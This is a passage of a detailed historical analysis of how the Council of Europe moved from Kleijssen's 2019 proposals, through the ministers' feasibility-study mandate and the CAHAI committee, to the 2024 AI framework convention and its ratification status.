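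Kleijssen made two further arguments in early 2019. The first was that law has a legitimacy that ethics lacks, because it applies to everyone and elected representatives have voted for it, whereas ethics can help an individual choose between conflicting values. The second was that there were so many codes, around 200 by his count that November, that it was hard to tell which principles had general support and which mainly protected the interests of the people who wrote them. He wanted firm limits for the gravest decisions. For example, algorithms should not interfere with doctors' end-of-life decisions, and statistical predictions of reoffending should not steer a criminal court towards imprisoning someone.

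These arguments work better for national laws than for a treaty, because government officials negotiate treaties and parliaments can usually only accept or reject the result. A framework convention may not pass Kleijssen's own test, because it leaves so much to each state. A person with a complaint would often have to rely on whatever national law followed. The treaty would still give the state a duty to provide such a law, which no code of ethics can impose.

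He also wanted the duties to apply to companies, not only governments. In the Leiden lecture, when states were negotiating the AI convention and had not agreed whether it should cover companies, he said that exempting the private sector would be like requiring state nuclear facilities to follow safety rules but not private ones.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Kleijssen's main example of the harm of having no binding rules came from the Netherlands, his own country. The Dutch tax authorities used an algorithm to look for fraud among families who received childcare benefits, and ordered many of them to pay back large sums. In the Leiden lecture, he said the authorities had accused up to 35,000 people of fraud, wrongly in 94 percent of cases. He told Tech For Good about a single mother of three with an income of €1,000 a month who had to repay €100,000 within six months. Children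 were also taken into care, more than 1,000 according to the interview and some 3,000 according to the lecture.

The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021. That October the Venice Commission, which had examined the affair at the Dutch parliament's request, observed that algorithms had made the discrimination systematic.

"None of the boxes were ticked", Kleijssen said. Nobody had tested the system properly, no human supervised it and nobody recognised its biases. The missing safeguards are close to those the participants in Helsinki had asked for. He added that the tax authorities perhaps had an ethical standard, but that the parents could not have enforced it in court.

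The scandal became a political crisis only after the Helsinki conference, so it illustrates his argument but cannot have been its origin. It also had causes that a law on AI would not have removed. The authorities and courts read Dutch law so strictly that a family could lose a whole year's benefit over a small shortfall in its own contribution. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading until October 2019. The parents already had binding rights under the European Convention on Human Rights and data protection law. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, but it did so in 2021, years too late for most of the families.

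Kleijssen called the lack of AI governance only "one of the factors". The affair is strong evidence that voluntary standards are not enough, but weaker evidence that a treaty would have prevented the harm. Specific duties to test such systems and tell people about them might have exposed the bias sooner, because parents could hardly challenge a selection method they did not know about.

### Does regulation slow innovation?

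Some economics ministries feared that common rules would hold Europe back in a race with the United States and China. The worry has some basis, because lawmakers write rules for the technology they know, which may soon be out of date, and a small company cannot pay for lawyers and audits as easily as Microsoft can.

Kleijssen answered on the Berlin panel in November 2019 that governments regulate aircraft and medicines very heavily and that both industries still produce a great deal that is new. Clara Neppel of the IEEE, an engineers' association that writes technical standards, had already used the aviation comparison in Helsinki. Joe McNamee, a member of MSI-AUT, developed it in Berlin, saying that an airliner can have millions of parts from hundreds of suppliers, yet it would be preposterous to conclude that nobody can assign responsibility for a failure or that safety rules are an unfair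 burden on inventors.

Nobody on the panel defended the objection that regulation stifles innovation. Kutterer said she had never liked that slogan. She thought rules might turn innovation in a different direction, but a common minimum standard would help companies that already wanted to respect human rights.

Aviation and pharmaceuticals show that an industry can be both heavily regulated and inventive, but not how much more it would have invented under lighter rules or whether similar rules would suit AI. Neppel herself credited the safety of modern aviation to a mixture of social norms, education, legislation and self-regulation.

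An aircraft is also easier to assess, since the regulator knows what it is for. A European Commission official in the Berlin audience asked how a developer could assess a system's impact on human rights early on, when its final use might be unknown. David Reichel, of the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, replied that there was no clear guidance yet and that much depended on context. A treaty of general principles can leave such details to later rules and is less likely to go out of date. But until those rules exist, developers will not know exactly what they have to do.

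## How did the ministers come to set up an AI committee?

Kleijssen had promised the Helsinki conference that the Council of Europe would explore whether a legal instrument on AI was feasible. He could not order that work himself, because the Committee of Ministers decides whether to set up a committee of governments and give it a budget. The Ministers' Deputies did so on 11 September 2019, six and a half months after the conference. By then Jagland and the foreign ministers had each reworded the proposal, and some of their changes affected what the new committee could do.

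### Jagland's report to the ministers

Jagland put the proposal to governments in April, in a report for the ministers' session in Helsinki the following month. He named AI, forced labour and rising inequality as three challenges that needed new legal standards. The part on AI is less than three pages long, and much of the report is about the organisation's own troubles. Politicians in several countries were attacking the European Court of Human Rights, Russia had not paid its contribution for almost two years, and the secretariat had lost 230 posts since 2010.

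Jagland repeated the February declaration's warning about subliminal influence, and cited the declaration to show that the ministers were already worried about private technologies for which states had agreed no common rules. He was blunter than the ministers in naming the Cambridge Analytica affair and in warning of a "data monopoly" controlled by a few multinational companies. The ministers had taken the word "monopolies" out of their own text.

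He then listed what the organisation had done so far, including the study on algorithms, the ethical charter for courts and a draft recommendation on algorithmic systems. He thought this was not enough and wanted "clear, binding and enforceable rules", but he formally asked the ministers only to "explore the feasibility of a new legal instrument setting a framework" for the development, design and application of AI.

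This passage is much closer to Kleijssen's closing remarks in Helsinki than to Jagland's speech there, which mentioned a "binding Framework Convention". It is unclear who wrote the passage. Kleijssen's staff may have drafted it for Jagland, or the two men may have agreed on the wording before the conference.

### The Assembly's motion

The Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) had also heard about a possible treaty. On 10 April its political affairs committee put forward a motion, *Need for democratic governance of artificial intelligence* (2019). The committee noted that "the drafting of a new legal instrument is being considered" and asked for the Assembly to take part in the discussions from an early stage.

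The Assembly's members do not work for the secretariat, so their motion is useful evidence that talk of a legal instrument had spread beyond Jagland and Kleijssen by five weeks before the ministers decided. It is weaker evidence of what governments thought, because the committee did not say who was considering the instrument. The committee mentioned the Helsinki conference, so its members may have picked up the idea from the speeches there.

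The motion also marks a change in the Assembly, which in 2017 had asked the ministers for guidelines on AI. The committee now saw an "urgent need" for national and international regulatory frameworks. It worried about governments as well as companies, since states could use AI for censorship and mass surveillance. But a motion only proposes that the Assembly take up a subject, and the Assembly had not yet voted on any of this.

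### The decision of 17 May

The foreign ministers met on 17 May in Finlandia Hall, where the AI conference had taken place in February. In *A shared responsibility for democratic security in Europe* (Council of Europe, 2019), their decision on Jagland's report, they agreed to keep looking for gaps in existing European standards and to develop recommendations, guidelines and codes of conduct for particular sectors. They also instructed their Deputies to examine the feasibility of a legal framework for AI.

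Kleijssen had promised these three steps in February, in the same order. The feasibility study was not in the conference conclusions, so in including it the ministers followed Kleijssen and Jagland rather than the conference participants.

The Deputies turned the instruction into terms of reference for a new committee, the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), and changed the wording once more:

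| | Who was to act | Task | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleijssen, 27 February | "we" | "explore the feasibility" | "legal instrument" with a general framework |
| Jagland, April | Committee of Ministers | "explore the feasibility" | "new legal instrument" |
| Ministers, 17 May | Ministers' Deputies | "examine the feasibility and potential elements" after consultations | "legal framework" |
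| Deputies, 11 September | CAHAI | "complete the feasibility study and produce the potential elements" after "broad" consultations | "legal framework" |

The ministers softened the proposal by changing "instrument" to "framework". A legal instrument is a single text, and Jagland presumably meant a treaty. A legal framework could be a treaty, but it could also be several texts, some binding and some not. The ministers also dropped the word "new", which left open the possibility that existing treaties already covered most of what was needed. They did not adopt Jagland's call for binding rules.

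The "potential elements", by contrast, brought the committee closer to drafting rules. A feasibility study alone could end with a yes or no, but setting out the elements meant writing down what the rules might contain, such as a right to have a human review a decision, and such a list is already the beginning of a draft. The Deputies strengthened this requirement in September. The committee's main task in the terms of reference was still to "examine" the matter, but its specific tasks were to "complete" a study and "produce" the elements, so it had to deliver both.

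The ministers also added the consultations, which gave companies and campaigners a say before governments had agreed on anything. Describing the consultations as "broad" probably made little difference, since nobody had proposed narrow ones.

The ministers allowed for "other instruments" besides sector guidelines, but only "if required". The conference participants had set a similar condition. The ministers did not apply this condition to the feasibility study, so the Deputies could start on it at once.

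AI was the only one of Jagland's three challenges for which the ministers ordered a study of a possible legal framework. On forced labour, he had suggested considering a protocol to the existing treaty on human trafficking, but the ministers only told their Deputies to examine "ways of strengthening action". On inequality, they underlined the need to address the problem and invited more states to join the European Social Charter, a treaty on social rights.

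The ministers gave no reasons in their decision. When the Council of Europe announced the new committee on 12 September, its press office said the ministers had found the study necessary because AI was developing so fast, which may well have been their reason.

### How CAHAI worked

The terms of reference, which the Council of Europe reproduced in its October 2019 information note, ran until 31 December 2021. CAHAI had to present a progress report by 31 May 2020, with "specific proposals for further action". It also had to take account of existing treaties and work in other international organisations, to avoid duplicating existing rules.

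All 47 member states could send one or more representatives, but only one from each state could vote. The Deputies asked for people "of the highest possible rank" who knew about digital governance and the legal side of AI.

Many others could attend and speak without a vote:

- the European Union
- the five observer states, which are Canada, the Holy See, Japan, Mexico and the United States
- other international organisations, such as the OECD and UNESCO
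- the Council of Europe's own bodies, including the Assembly, the Court and the Commissioner for Human Rights
- internet companies that were partners of the Council of Europe
- civil society groups, academics and other private companies

The United States, home of Google and Microsoft, could therefore comment on everything but had no power to block decisions. The partner companies took part through the partnership scheme that Kleijssen had reportedly initiated. In a 2022 speech (EuroDIG, *Keynote 02 2022*), he counted 26 companies and associations at CAHAI's meetings, along with NGOs and youth organisations. Israel also asked to join the discussions and attended.

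This made CAHAI very different from MSI-AUT, where almost half the members represented no state. Every government had a seat in CAHAI, so a majority there would be a fair sign of what the ministers might later accept. But it also meant that only governments, which use AI themselves, could vote on whether they needed new rules.

CAHAI had a small budget. The Deputies planned €40,000 for a single three-day meeting in 2019 and €113,600 for each of the next two years, mainly for travel, interpretation and translation. The €113,600 was more than three times MSI-AUT's annual budget, but CAHAI had to bring people from 47 countries to Strasbourg. Its secretariat had one administrator's post and half an assistant's, half a post more than MSI-AUT's. Kleijssen's directorate seems to have provided the secretariat, because the Deputies budgeted for CAHAI under "Information society and internet governance",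 his field. A later version of the terms, the Council of Europe's *Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2019), increases the committee's bureau, or steering group, from seven members to nine but keeps the same budget for 2020 and 2021.

CAHAI first met in Strasbourg from 18 to 20 November 2019. Its members elected Gregor Strojin, a state secretary in Slovenia's justice ministry, as president and Peggy Valcke, a law professor at KU Leuven in Belgium, as vice-president. The Council of Europe's leaflet *CAHAI Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence* lists both and describes the task as a feasibility study for a "horizontal legal instrument", meaning one text covering all sectors, on which more specialised texts could build. The ministers had avoided the word "instrument" for this part of the work, but the secretariat was using it again.

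### What Kleijssen told the public

Kleijssen went further than the leaflet. On 19 June 2019, a month after the ministers' decision, he moderated a session at EuroDIG, an annual European meeting on internet policy. According to the transcript, EuroDIG's *Emerging technologies and human rights* (2019), he said the foreign ministers had given the Council of Europe a present for its recent 70th birthday, an instruction to "start working on a binding, legal instrument" on AI.

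The ministers had in fact ordered only a study of whether a legal framework was feasible and what it might contain, and their decision on AI does not include the word "binding". Live captioners produced the transcript and may have misheard a word. But Clément Perarnaud, who covered the session in Digital Watch's *Emerging technologies and human rights* (2019), also reported a "new mandate to establish a legal instrument". Kleijssen evidently left out the feasibility study, whatever his exact words were.

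According to the session's agreed messages, everyone, including companies, wanted some form of regulation, but they disagreed on how far it should reach and whether it should be binding. Max Senges of Google defended starting with ethics, though he also wanted rules on liability for AI. Lise Fuhr, who represented European telecoms companies, did not want different rules in every EU country. Kleijssen pointed out that the Council of Europe had 47 member states, compared with the EU's 27 or 28.

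By November his description was closer to what the ministers had decided. In Berlin, a week after CAHAI's first meeting, he said that 47 governments had "decided to start working on a legal framework", according to the Internet Governance Forum's transcript. "Legal framework" was the ministers' own term, and he no longer called it binding. But he added that it would have "rights and obligations", which amounts to much the same thing, and again he did not mention that CAHAI first had to find out whether a framework was feasible. Digital Watch's report on the session, *Human rights & AI wrongs* (2019), also says that the governments agreed to start work on legal frameworks.

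Kleijssen's version had some basis. CAHAI did have to produce the elements of a framework, which gave him some reason to say "start working". He also told the Berlin audience that the Council of Europe was already discussing whether to make human rights impact assessments obligatory, a question that only makes sense if rules are on the way. But a feasibility study can conclude that nothing new is needed, and anyone who heard him in 2019 would have thought that governments had already ruled this out. He described the mandate more accurately in his 2022 speech, when the outcome was known, saying that the study was to check whether existing laws and ethical charters gave people enough protection.

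### Justice ministries and economics ministries

Governments were less united than "47 governments decided" suggests. Kleijssen said in Berlin that many of them were having "an intense internal debate, not to say disagreement" over whether regulation would stifle innovation.

Kleijssen told Tech For Good in 2022 that most member states had no settled position on AI when the work began, and that most still had none. He said several ministries in each country dealt with AI and had "competing agendas", with justice ministries leaning towards common rules and some economics ministries at first fearing for innovation. In his speech that June, he admitted there was "still a bit of a concern" about innovation, although by then he thought virtually all member states wanted a treaty.

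Kleijssen did not name any country, and he had an interest in suggesting that governments had overcome their doubts. The split was probably less clear than he implied. For example, Finland's justice minister had told the February conference that self-regulation was also needed and had not asked for new laws.

Still, such a division would help explain the wording of the May 2019 decision. Foreign ministers took that decision, and they were responsible for neither the courts nor the economy. They could approve a study without first getting their colleagues at home to agree on a treaty. The disagreement then moved to CAHAI, where each country had one vote and could not support a treaty for its justice ministry while opposing it for its economics ministry.

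### What became of the three steps

CAHAI completed its feasibility study, including the promised search for gaps, in December 2020. According to Kleijssen's 2022 speech, the committee's members concluded unanimously that existing laws and ethical charters covered some aspects of AI but did not protect people sufficiently. During 2021 CAHAI worked out the elements of a possible treaty, such as human oversight, remedies and telling people when they are dealing with a machine.

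The promised guidance to governments came sooner, in April 2020, when the Committee of Ministers adopted a recommendation on the human rights impacts of algorithmic systems. MSI-AUT had drafted the recommendation, which is the longer of the two texts the experts had planned in March 2018. Access Now had commented on the draft, and its *Algorithmic accountability* supported the demands for transparency and for open public procurement of such systems.

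The treaty took longest. A successor committee began negotiations in April 2022 and was told to finish by November 2023, but it didn't complete the draft until March 2024, about a year after Kleijssen had left his post. The foreign ministers adopted the convention in Strasbourg on 17 May 2024, as Agence Europe reported, five years to the day after they had ordered the feasibility study.

The Council of Europe's AI treaty is a framework convention, as Jagland had suggested in 2019, but it only partly meets Kleijssen's demand that companies should have the same duties as governments. States must apply its principles to their own authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. They must also address the risks from other private companies, but they can choose how. Norway has declared that it will apply the principles to companies directly. The EU will rely on its AI Act, and Ukraine has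 promised "other appropriate measures" without listing them.

The convention is not yet in force. In late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, 20 states and the EU, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database. Fifteen of the states belong to the Council of Europe, and the others are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Signing has been slow since the end of the first year, when Wahl counted 16 countries and the EU in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. Albania was the latest to sign, on 15 June 2026.

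Only the EU has ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026. To enter into force, the convention needs ratification by five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from members. The convention then enters into force after at least three months. If all four had come in December 2026, that date would be 1 April 2027.
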